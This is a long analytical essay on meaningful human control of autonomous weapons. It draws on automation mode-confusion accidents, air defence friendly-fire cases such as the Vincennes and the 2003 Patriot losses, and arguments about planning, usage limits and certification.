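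On the cockpit recording, the captain points out that the first officer has triggered the lever, so the crew were not simply unaware of the mode. But they seem not to have understood how the autopilot behaved in that mode or how to get out of it. Both pilots died, so the commission had to infer their beliefs from the recordings. It blamed their handling of the aircraft and their limited understanding of the autopilot, but also the lack of a direct warning that the stabiliser had moved so far out of position.

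In 1993, Airbus had offered a modification that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard enough on the column in go-around mode, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too low and too slowly and hit a seawall. Three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes how the autopilot and automatic throttle interacted.

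The aircraft was too high, so the pilot selected a mode called "flight level change", which he expected to reduce thrust and speed up the descent. But the selected altitude was above the aircraft, so the automation began a climb. When he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, the automatic throttle changed to "hold", a mode in which it does not control speed.

The pilot survived. He had thought the throttle would resume control of the speed and never let it fall below a safe minimum, according to a talk by two of the investigators reported in *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015). The throttle did have such a safeguard, but not in "hold" mode. The mode display highlighted a change for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed, and the pilot flying took at least 24.

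The flight directors, which display steering guidance, were also involved. Each pilot had one, and the instructor turned off only the other pilot's. According to AINonline's *Asiana 214*, Asiana argued that turning both off together would have restored automatic speed control. A pilot would have had to know that a display switch could affect the engines.

The NTSB's probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the accidental loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed, and a late decision to go around. It listed fatigue and the complexity of the automation as contributing factors, and faulted Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for describing the automation inadequately. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014) reported that Asiana blamed both the throttles and its pilots, while Boeing held the pilots solely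 responsible. Investigators could offer only possible reasons for the late go-around, including that each pilot thought the other was responsible for starting it.

### USS John S. McCain

The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017, and ten sailors died. The crew were confused about which of several consoles controlled the rudder and which controlled the engines, but no autopilot was counteracting their commands.

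The commanding officer saw the helmsman struggling to steer and adjust speed at once. According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, he ordered the work divided, with thrust control moving to a neighbouring station called the lee helm. Steering moved there as well during the transfer. Video from the official report, cited by Professional Mariner, shows that at 05:20:39 steering changed both its station and its mode, from "backup manual" to "computer-assisted manual". The helmsman believed the steering had failed, but it was working and had only stopped responding to his console.

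The transfer had also separated the controls for the two propellers, which had been moving together. When the order came to slow down, the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left propeller, and the ship turned left faster. Minutes later, sailors at a steering station in the stern took control. Their station was already set to 33 degrees left, so the rudder swung further in the wrong direction. The ships collided at about 5:24.

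The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. Contributing factors included the crew's loss of situation awareness and the use of backup manual mode, which let crew at one station take over the steering without the agreement of crew at the other. The board's findings, reproduced in the boating magazine PassageMaker, also state that the touch-screen design made the operators' errors more likely.

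It is still uncertain who transferred the steering. The NTSB thought the transfer probably started at the lee helm, but Soule notes in a commentary on the report that both sailors involved said they were transferring thrust.

### The example munition after a lost link

If the example munition loses its link before an approval, it keeps circling. A brigade that loses many munitions to jamming might order a version with a different rule. After 60 seconds without contact, this version's engagement setting changes from "approval" to "veto". The operator can't veto an attack while the link is down, so the munition attacks any nominated target after 30 seconds. When the link returns, the setting stays at "veto" until the operator changes it, and a small label on the screen reads "VETO" instead of "APPROVAL".

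The operator's model of the munition has one rule, which is that it attacks only after an approval. Running that model beside the machine, as Rushby did, gives this sequence:

| Event | What the operator's model predicts | What the munition does |
|---|---|---|
| The link fails for 20 seconds and returns | Approval is still needed | Approval is still needed |
| The link fails again, this time for 70 seconds | Approval is still needed | Changes to "veto" after 60 seconds |
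| The link returns | Approval is still needed | Stays at "veto" |
| The munition nominates a vehicle | It waits for an answer | Starts a 30-second countdown |
| The operator studies the picture for 30 seconds | It keeps circling | Dives |

An operator who needs two minutes to judge a nomination properly is still studying the picture when the dive begins, 30 seconds after the nomination. If the dive lasts 20 seconds, the explosion comes 50 seconds after the nomination. The operator may still abort in time, but only after recognising from the moving picture that the vehicle has begun an attack nobody approved. A hasty operator who rejected the vehicle after ten seconds would have stopped the strike, so taking more care makes the outcome worse here.

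The first, shorter interruption adds to the danger because it led the operator to expect that a lost link changes nothing. The screen may also look much the same after 20 seconds without contact as it does after 70.

A designer could make the munition return to "approval" as soon as contact resumes. That would remove the surprise in the table, but the munition could still attack by itself while contact is lost. Rushby's final check requires the model and the machine to agree only after the operator acts, and an operator without a link cannot act. The repaired munition could therefore pass that check and still carry out strikes that nobody had approved. Even an operator who fully understood the munition's behavior would have no control over those strikes.

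The operator's approval is a safeguard only while the approval setting is on. In this version, the level of automation for the attack decision rises from 5 to 6 without any action by the operator, and rises further during the interruption. Anyone who counts the approval as evidence of human control therefore needs to know which events can switch the setting off and how the operator would find out.

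### How well the remedies work

Defenders of divided autonomy can reply that these are faults of design and training that engineers know how to correct. Sarter and Woods partly agree, blaming clumsy use of the technology rather than automation itself. They recommend fewer and simpler modes, training in real situations, and displays that show what the automation is doing and will do next. They also discuss requiring everyone involved to consent to a change, but warn that constant checking would use up much of the effort that automation saves.

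Simplifying the modes has the clearest logic behind it, because operators cannot confuse modes that have been removed. Rushby's final design shows that this can work for a small part of an autopilot, at least in a model. The accidents also support simplification. Airbus changed the A320's autopilot interface after the Strasbourg crash, and its modification for the A300 was designed to prevent the kind of struggle that occurred at Nagoya. On the McCain, according to NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, a mode with a safeguard against accidental steering transfers was available, but the crew was using the mode without it. Pressing an emergency button would also have returned steering to the helm, and the NTSB thought this would probably have prevented the collision.

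Training has a weaker record. An Asiana ground instructor told investigators that he had warned his students, including the pilot of Flight 214, about the gap in the throttle's protection. FlightGlobal reports that the pilot was still "astonished" when the throttle did not maintain speed, and that other Boeing pilots had shown a similar lack of understanding. One of the investigators in Rosenkrans's account cited a 2012 study in which 60 percent of pilots said they had needed about three months of flying with the automation to feel comfortable with it. A loitering munition's operator may finish training in a day and never get three months of practice.

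Displays help only if people look at them at the right moment. Asiana's instructor was busy changing the flaps when the pilot selected "flight level change", and afterwards the crew paid too little attention to the airspeed because they believed the throttle was controlling it. Sarter and Woods suggested signaling such changes through sound or touch, because pilots are often looking at something else. After a lost link, the munition's software could hide each new picture until the operator confirmed the current setting. This would take a second or two and be much harder to miss than a label in the corner.

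Good figures on how many errors any of these remedies prevents in everyday use are hard to find. AeroSafety World (2008) was still reporting calls for airlines to act on common mode errors, and Barshi, citing work from 2024, writes that people continue to struggle with supervising automation. The problem could persist even if the remedies work, because new aircraft bring new modes.

### Arguing from accidents

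These four cases are well documented because they ended in disaster. Nobody writes an official report on the thousands of flights on which a crew lost track of a mode and noticed in time, or on which the automation prevented a crash. To use invented figures, if pilots lost track of a mode once in every 1,000 flights and failed to recover from one in 10,000 of those lapses, ten million flights would produce 10,000 lapses and one crash. If the same automation had prevented 20 other crashes, the accident files would still include only the crash that happened.

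Each accident also had several causes. A ground proximity warning might have prevented the Air Inter 148 crash, and better-rested crews might have prevented the Asiana 214 crash and the McCain collision. The accidents show that trained crews can misunderstand how their subsystems interact, with fatal results, but not how often this happens or whether a less divided design would have been safer.

Simulator studies partly avoid this problem because they include the people who do well. Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a mission that included an aborted take-off. Sixty-five percent did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, and another 15 percent could explain the modes afterwards but had not used that knowledge at the time. Only four pilots handled the automation completely correctly, and one of them said he was just following the standard procedure. The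 results show that misunderstandings were common among pilots who had not crashed, but the percentages are not error rates for ordinary flights, because Sarter and Woods chose situations likely to expose gaps in pilots' understanding.

Mode confusion can also be used to argue for more automation, which makes it an awkward argument for critics of divided autonomy. If a munition always attacked without approval, no one would be confused about whether it needed approval. Removing the automatic settings simplifies the munition just as effectively and keeps a person in the decision, but more munitions will then be wasted because of jamming.

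With weapons, selection may have the opposite effect and hide mode confusion. An airliner carries recorders built to survive a crash, and civilian investigators publish what they find. The public seldom sees a comparable analysis of a weapon, apart from a few inquiries such as those into the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems. A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks. If it attacked while its link was down, its operator would see only a frozen picture, as if the enemy had shot it down.

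## The record of air defence systems

Aegis and Patriot are air defence systems, which have divided work between people and machines for longer than any other type of weapon. These systems detect incoming aircraft, missiles or shells and shoot them down, often with very little time to act. In the Second World War, gunners followed an enemy plane by hand while their gunsights corrected for its movement. This was too slow against the supersonic aircraft and low-flying missiles that came later. By 1980 the US Navy had Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect, track and fire on a missile by itself.

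*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) traces this history and describes the usual division of work. Radars detect and track objects, a command module identifies them and ranks them by urgency, and launchers fire interceptors. In manual mode, a person authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever fits its settings unless someone stops it. Patriot, the US Army's main system, shows its crew the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen and sends coded queries to aircraft to check whether they are friendly. According to MIT Technology Review, each interceptor then steers by its own radar. Patriot's manual mode is close to the example munition's automation profile, since a person approves what software has nominated.

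Refusing to fire is more dangerous in air defence, however. If the munition's operator rejects a good nomination, the army loses a target, but a ship's captain who holds fire may lose the ship. In May 1987, the captain of the frigate USS Stark decided not to engage an Iraqi jet, and the jet's missiles killed 37 of his crew.

### A catalogue of 28 systems

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 countries have operated. Eleven are short-range guns and missiles, eleven protect a wider area, and six defend against ballistic missiles. The selection covers the leading manufacturers and the decades since the 1970s. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had considered two of the systems, Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, compatible with meaningful human control because they operate within tight limits, shoot at munitions and let a person override them.

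Bode and Watts collected what manufacturers, defence ministries, think tanks and journalists had published about each system, and looked at how upgrades had changed the operator's role. Their rough indicators of automation were the time from detection to firing in automatic mode and the number of targets the system can handle at once. Five of the short-range systems reportedly respond in about six seconds. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at a time.

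Bode and Watts conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in some situations, because the systems work too fast and in too complex a way for operators to deliberate, and because decades of small upgrades have left operators with less and less to decide. They add that armed forces have come to treat this reduced role as normal without any public debate. For control to be meaningful, they argue, operators must understand the situation around them and how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses. Operators must also be able to scrutinise the system's output, for instance by comparing it with other intelligence, and have a means of aborting the attack.

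The catalogue supports only part of this conclusion. The machine can respond in six seconds, but crews may usually take longer. The rules for when a crew may use automatic mode are often secret, manufacturers may exaggerate, and failed tests rarely become public. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023 that researchers generally cannot verify from open sources what part an operator plays in authorising a strike. The claim about meaningless control therefore depends mostly on five well-documented failures, including the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. Like the airliner crashes, these cases cannot show how often crews supervise such systems well.

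### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines a long-range radar with computers, displays and missiles. Aegis recorded its own data, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry could compare those data with what the crew remembered. The results are in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

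| | What the data showed | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Identity code | A code of the type civilian aircraft use, throughout | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude in the last minute | Climbing from about 11,000 to 13,000 feet | Descending |
| Speed in the last minute | Almost steady, between 370 and 385 knots | Increasing |
| Position | Inside a civil air corridor, three to four miles from its centre line | Leaving the usual route and moving into an attack position |

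The false identity code probably arose from a mismatch between two subsystems. When the identification supervisor selected an aircraft's symbol on his screen, the symbol moved with the aircraft, but the area from which his equipment read identity codes stayed where it was until he moved it by hand. He left it over the airport at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought the signal that the supervisor attributed to the airliner came from a military aircraft on the ground there.

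The incorrect altitude reports are harder to explain, because the sailor who made most of them had the correct figure on his console. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of an attack unconsciously makes the evidence fit that belief. Yet other crew members correctly gave the airliner's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, in warnings they broadcast to it.

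Bode and Watts, drawing on later accounts, put more of the blame on Aegis, which had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131. Track number 4474 then belonged to a Navy aircraft far away, so anyone who looked it up would have seen the wrong aircraft's altitude. The inquiry concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred on the data link between ships, but its timeline records an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds, when the Navy aircraft was 110 miles away.

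Captain Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, with one of his guns out of action and the ship turning hard. His large screens could not display altitude, and he did not normally use the small readout that could. When an officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, the captain raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. He had intended to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away. By then he had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and the first report that it was descending had come only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

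The frigate USS Sides, which did not have Aegis, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because it had sent out no fighter radar signals and partly because of how far from his ship it would pass. The second reason depended on the position of the Sides, so the two captains' decisions are less comparable than they look.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

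During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The software had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The identification subsystem could have exposed such errors, but the Tornado did not answer Patriot's query. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the coded identification system had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many earlier exercises. The board also found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share and compare their tracks, though people tended to assume they did. A battery could therefore be "very much alone", with little for its crew to check an icon against.

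British investigators, quoted by Bode and Watts, criticised the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles because engineers had based them on the many types available worldwide instead of the threat known to exist in Iraq. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Even rare errors were dangerous, because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every

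41,000 / 2 = 20,500 sorties

Measured that way, the system almost never made a mistake, but 2 of its 11 engagements (18 percent) were against its own side. It performed very well against missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success in nine attempts.

It is unclear how much the crews decided. The board described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, and Bode and Watts write that US forces used the automatic mode. But according to the British account, the crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado. If so, a person approved the shot but had almost no information that could have shown it was wrong.

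John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who investigated how Patriot crews had come to be in this position, reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified aircraft. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and crews' training and procedures did not cover it. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its users still believed that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Training consisted largely of drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

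Hawley traces the crews' errors to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Engineers automated what they could and left operators with whatever remained, much as Bainbridge had described in industrial plants. Nobody established whether people could do this work. Hawley writes that the Army "edged into" the situation, as each upgrade moved the crew a little further from controlling the system towards watching it.

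### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew fired two missiles from a Tor-M1, a vehicle-mounted short-range system, and shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. The account in Bode and Watts relies on press reports and on what Iranian officials said in the first days, so it is much less reliable than the Vincennes record.

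According to an Iranian general, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, air defence units had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles, and the operator mistook the airliner for one. The operator tried to get authorisation from his superiors but could not reach them, because of either jamming or heavy network traffic. He had about ten seconds to interpret what he saw.

The Tor's radar covers a small area, and its crew apparently had no full picture of the civilian flights around them. The operator did have some evidence suggesting an airliner, namely the aircraft's speed, altitude and position in a civil corridor. To act on it, he would have had to question the warnings he had just received, in a few seconds and without advice.

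The failed call is similar to the lost link in the example munition. Iran required a second person to approve the operator's decision to fire, but when communications failed, the operator fired without approval. Such a safeguard works only if crews hold fire when they lose contact, and that rule is hard to impose on a crew who believe a missile is about to hit them.

### Which failures more automation might have prevented

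Bode and Watts object that blaming "human error" for these losses distracts from how automation shapes the operator's work. But in at least one case people misread correct data, which suggests instead that the machine should have done more.

| Case | Independent evidence | Time | Chance to refuse | Condition most clearly missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | The captain's own readout, a colleague's warning and another ship | 3 minutes 40 seconds, with under a minute at close range | Real, though he feared for his ship | Understanding the situation |
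| Patriot, 2003 | Very little | About a minute for the Tornado | Weak, because training discouraged doubt | Understanding the system |
| Flight 752 | Speed, altitude and position, but no full picture of civilian traffic | About ten seconds | Apparently available, but under extreme pressure | Understanding the situation |

The Vincennes case offers the best support for more automation. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from his ship's computers. Inadequate training is a weak explanation, because the inquiry judged the crew adequately trained except in one air-defence position. If a display had shown "ascending" in large letters, the crew could have seen that the reports of descent were false without looking for the altitude figure.

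That is an argument for automating the delivery of information, but it does not show that Aegis should have made the decision to fire. Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another. The crew, following standing instructions, had labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. A program that made the same assumption might also have fired at an unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings. Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the altitude report was unlikely to have been decisive. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it might have been "pivotal".

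Patriot's software was wrong about both aircraft, so removing the crew would not have saved either one. These losses closely fit the case against divided autonomy. Yet automation in other subsystems, such as a reliable identification system or automatic comparison of tracks with other radars, might have shown that an aircraft was friendly before anyone had to make a judgment. The Defense Science Board asked for both technical repairs and more operator control. Hawley also wanted soldiers to make the final decisions, but with much more expertise.

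Flight 752 is harder to attribute to human or machine error because nobody outside Iran could establish which mode the Tor was in. Bode and Watts think it was probably in manual mode, since an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have classified it as one. In that case, the operator made an error that the classifier might have avoided. But in automatic mode the Tor reportedly targets everything it does not recognise as friendly, so it could have shot down the airliner without mistaking it for a missile.

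### Changes afterwards, and attacks by many drones

No one in the Vincennes crew faced discipline after the inquiry. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The inquiry had recommended showing altitude on the large screens and investigating a way to make the identification reader follow the selected aircraft. Both changes would remove tasks that the stressed crew had done badly. Bode and Watts report that a seven-year research project followed and led to several changes in the Aegis interface.

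The Army responded to the Patriot losses by tightening authority. Crews had to get specific permission from the Air Force before engaging. This "took Patriot out of the fight", as Hawley put it in a later paper that Bode and Watts quote, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for such a request. Training became slightly longer but changed little in kind. Developers also produced new software to address many of the faults the war had exposed. An additional approval can supply the independent check that the crews lacked, but only when the target is slow enough to leave time for it.

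Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences fire lethally, but it has never defined the phrase. Hawley thought that in practice little more than a "warm body" at the controls could satisfy the requirement. Neither this law nor the US directive's exemption for some supervised defences guarantees that the supervisor has time to assess a target.

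Attacks by large numbers of drones make that problem worse in a different way from fast missiles. Suppose a radar detects targets 15 kilometres away. A missile flying at 300 metres a second arrives in 50 seconds, while a drone flying at 50 metres a second takes

15,000 / 50 = 300 seconds

One drone therefore leaves the crew six times as long as the missile. But if 100 drones arrive together and one person has to approve each engagement, the average falls to

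300 / 100 = 3 seconds per drone

even before allowing for the time an interceptor needs to reach its target. More operators would help, as long as they had separate targets and enough information about each. Better sensors could help too. Thales, which makes the French Crotale system, says its infrared camera lets an operator distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, which a radar symbol cannot do. That gives the operator new evidence, but not the time to study 100 pictures.

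A commander could instead approve a whole group at once, such as every slow object approaching from the east. This would save time and might be safe over an empty sea. Over a battlefield where the army's own drones were returning from the same direction, the approval could also cover many friendly aircraft. The crew would then depend on the identification subsystem to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

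## Control through planning, limits of use and certification

Long before anyone fires a weapon, other people have chosen the kinds of target to attack, studied some of the targets, selected a weapon and written the rules for its use. Several writers conclude that people control weapons mainly through these decisions, and that participants in the debate are looking for control in the wrong place. Bode and Watts drew nearly the opposite lesson from air defence, where they want people to exercise control at the point of use.

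### A pilot who never sees the target

In a 2018 post for the ICRC, Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who spoke to more than 50 military practitioners about targeting, uses the example of a crewed aircraft to argue that people can exercise control through planning. An F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies to where the satellite-guided bombs can reach the compound, and presses the release when the aircraft's computer suggests it. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and makes no legal assessment.

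The pilot of an F-16 sees less of the target than the example munition's operator, who gets a picture, yet hardly anyone would call the F-16 an autonomous weapon. Ekelhof thinks one can argue either way about whether this pilot exercises meaningful control. She would rather ask whether the military as a whole controls its important targeting decisions, and calls this distributed control.

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes the six phases of NATO's targeting process. The last column shows how each phase applies to the example munition.

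| Phase | What people decide | For the example munition |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | What the force should achieve, and under what restrictions | Keep enemy armour away from the front, and spare the villages |
| Target development | Which targets to attack, after checking the intelligence and the law | Armoured vehicles and artillery near one road |
| Capabilities analysis | Which weapon to use, and how much civilian harm to expect | A loitering munition with a small warhead |
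| Commander's decision | Final approval, and which unit will attack | A brigade gets the task for one night |
| Planning and execution | The details of the mission, and then the attack | The crew draws the search area, and the operator approves a target |
| Assessment | Whether the attack worked and was lawful | Another drone inspects the wreck |

The operator's approval is a small part of the fifth phase, but the second phase also seems limited for this munition. Staff could spend weeks checking one compound for the F-16, whereas they can only check a category of vehicle for the munition because nobody knows yet which vehicles will use the road.

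Others have made similar arguments. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concluded that weapons could often lawfully perform targeting tasks without direct human input if people followed such steps and decided when and how to use the weapons. Heather Roff stressed in an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that "meaningful human control" never required physical control and covers the structures people create to manage war. She and Richard Moyes had earlier listed elements of such control, and their 2016 paper still called for human judgment in each attack. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, found from recent battlefield experience that a narrow focus on pulling the trigger would not adequately protect civilians. It recommended a "safety net" of good practice in targeting, policy and testing. That finding is a good reason to add protections before the attack,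 but it doesn't show that an army can safely remove human judgment from the attack itself.

Planning is also becoming more automated. Ekelhof warned in 2018 that software that determines what analysts see could influence targeting at least as much as an autonomous weapon does. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) reports that Israel uses AI-enabled databases to track and update thousands of targets, and that the United States uses Maven to manage and even automate its targeting workflows. A planner who accepts a target from such a system may be in much the same position as the munition's operator, although usually with more time.

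### Planners and engineers

In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, Umbrello (2021) argues that planning alone cannot secure control. He combines Ekelhof's account, which he calls the operational level, with a design level based on tracking and tracing. Planners restrict where a weapon goes and what it may do, while engineers make it respond to the planners' intentions. If planners ignore the design, they send out a weapon they don't understand. Engineers also need to understand operations to know whose intentions the weapon should follow. Umbrello therefore wants the people who plan operations to join the design team.

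He applies this to an autonomous weapon that kills civilians. If the deaths are within the harm that planners had judged proportionate, investigators can trace them to the briefing. If they exceed that harm, investigators look for a fault in how engineers designed the weapon to respond to human intentions.

This leaves out strikes on the wrong target. Suppose the planners accepted that a strike on a tank might kill two bystanders, and the munition instead hits a tractor and kills its driver. One death is below the estimate, but the estimate was for harm to bystanders near a lawful target, and the tractor was not a lawful target.

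### Limits in place of supervision

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can supervise or recall it after launch, as long as competent people have limited what it can do. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set a weapon's rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. In Wood's view, people need to be only in the policy loop.

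Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, similarly distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. They classify the design and testing rules in the Pentagon's directive as indirect control, and its rule about stopping or seeking an operator's input as direct control.

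Some of the limits Wood describes are physical. For example, a drone with a single grenade cannot bring down a tower block. Others concern where and when people use the weapon and what it may attack. His main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to tell tanks from cars, but cannot tell tanks from bulldozers. A competent user keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or launches it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines.

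Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, supports this approach by comparing an operator who identifies a single target with one who draws a box on a map and defines the targets inside it, using equally good data. She is not persuaded that there is a significant moral difference, unless one method works better. The condition of equally good data is hard to meet, though, because the person drawing the box has no data yet about the particular vehicles that will enter it.

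The earlier invented search area shows how much a limit can achieve. With 20 lawful targets among 1,000 other objects, 18 percent of the strikes were wrong even with a careful reviewer. Suppose scouts now report that ten of the targets are along one stretch of road, with only 50 other objects nearby. The army restricts the search to that stretch, removes the approval step and sends enough munitions to strike everything the software flags, which is still 90 percent of the targets and 2 percent of the other objects:

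correct strikes: 10 × 0.90 = 9

wrong strikes: 50 × 0.02 = 1

share of wrong strikes: 1 / (9 + 1) = 10 percent

The share of wrong strikes is lower than it was with the careful reviewer in the larger area, even though the software hasn't changed and nobody reviews its nominations. If that reviewer also checked the ten nominations and still caught 80 percent of the mistakes, the share would fall to about 2 percent.

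A time limit helps because the scouts' report gets older during the flight. If civilian vehicles reach the road at random, one every two hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives during the flight is

1 − e^(−hours / 2)

which is 22 percent for a half-hour flight and 86 percent for a four-hour one.

| Limit | How it compensates for automatic sensing and nomination | What it cannot prevent |
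|---|---|---|
| Area | Gives the software fewer ordinary objects to mistake for targets | Mistakes about objects that enter later or that scouts overlooked |
| Time | Leaves less time for the situation to change | Changes during the permitted period |
| Target type | Excludes types that civilians often use or that resemble civilian objects | Attacks on civilian or protected vehicles of a permitted type |
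| Number of strikes | Caps the total harm | A high share of wrong strikes |

The last limit is the bluntest because it reduces the number of wrong strikes without making each strike less likely to be wrong. At an error rate of 10 percent, 12 strikes would include 1.2 wrong ones on average, and four would include 0.4.

None of these limits would protect a press team in an armoured car that enters the area at the permitted time. More accurate recognition of vehicle types wouldn't help, because the munition would be correct to label the car an "armoured vehicle". It would also be correct about an armoured ambulance, or a tank whose crew is surrendering. Preventing these strikes requires information about the particular vehicle. Wood suggests loading the weapon with a list of markings that identify vehicles it must not attack, which could protect the ambulance if the red cross faces the camera.

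Wood accepts that mistakes will still happen. If a user knows that the anti-tank weapon might hit a bulldozer, and takes precautions, a strike on a bulldozer doesn't show that the user lacked control. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing also controls the grenade, even if it kills a civilian inside. Wood extends this to a person who fires blindly into the air, arguing that the person has meaningful control of the weapon and uses it criminally. But if control is that easy to have, establishing it does little to show that anyone judged the attack properly, and most of the proposed standards were meant to ensure proper judgment. Wood would leave the question of judgment to other legal and moral rules.

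He is more worried about software that recommends targets to people. Someone who sets limits has to think through the whole engagement in advance, whereas someone who defers to a recommendation has handed the decision to the software. On this view, approval may be the step in using the example munition that people control least. Adding that step doesn't undo the thinking the crew did before launch, but it does harm if the crew draws the area carelessly because they expect an operator to check the targets later.

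### From control to command

Two papers propose replacing "control" with "command". Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, considers weapons that act too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that people stop paying attention. She models her proposal on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. In an "advance control directive", commanders would authorise a weapon's future actions after working with it in trials and simulations, which could slow down or speed up its behaviour to a human pace. Devitt wants these preparations to satisfy the usual conditions of moral responsibility, including that a person knows enough and can reasonably foresee the consequences.

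The medical comparison is imperfect because patients' directives concern their own bodies, while a control directive concerns other people's lives. A doctor at the bedside can also interpret an unclear instruction, but there may be nobody to interpret a control directive when the weapon attacks.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) starts from mission command, a military practice in which commanders explain what they want to achieve and why, and let subordinates decide how. It gives the example of a fictional robotic vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly concealed route and tells the vehicle to report any deviation that adds more than 5 percent to the travel time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, but it takes the detour because the commander's main aim was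 to save the soldier. The commander approves the decision when contact returns.

A good human driver would probably have done the same, and Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as a success. The same freedom would be alarming in the example munition. Suppose its link fails and it detects a howitzer just outside the search area. The commander plainly wants to destroy artillery, so by the logic that justified the detour, the munition should cross the boundary and attack. But the crew may have drawn the boundary there to keep the munition away from a school. Wood's argument depends on limits that a weapon cannot reinterpret, whereas under mission command, good subordinates know when to depart from an instruction. An army would have to specify which limits are absolute, and for a weapon these should include area and target type.

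### Certifying the weapon

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, suggests replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". She bases her argument in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) on two real attacks.

In 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on a control aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters from the same aircraft didn't know. One investigation counted 130 human errors.

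In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had provided the coordinates, and faulty maps and a poor review contributed to the mistake.

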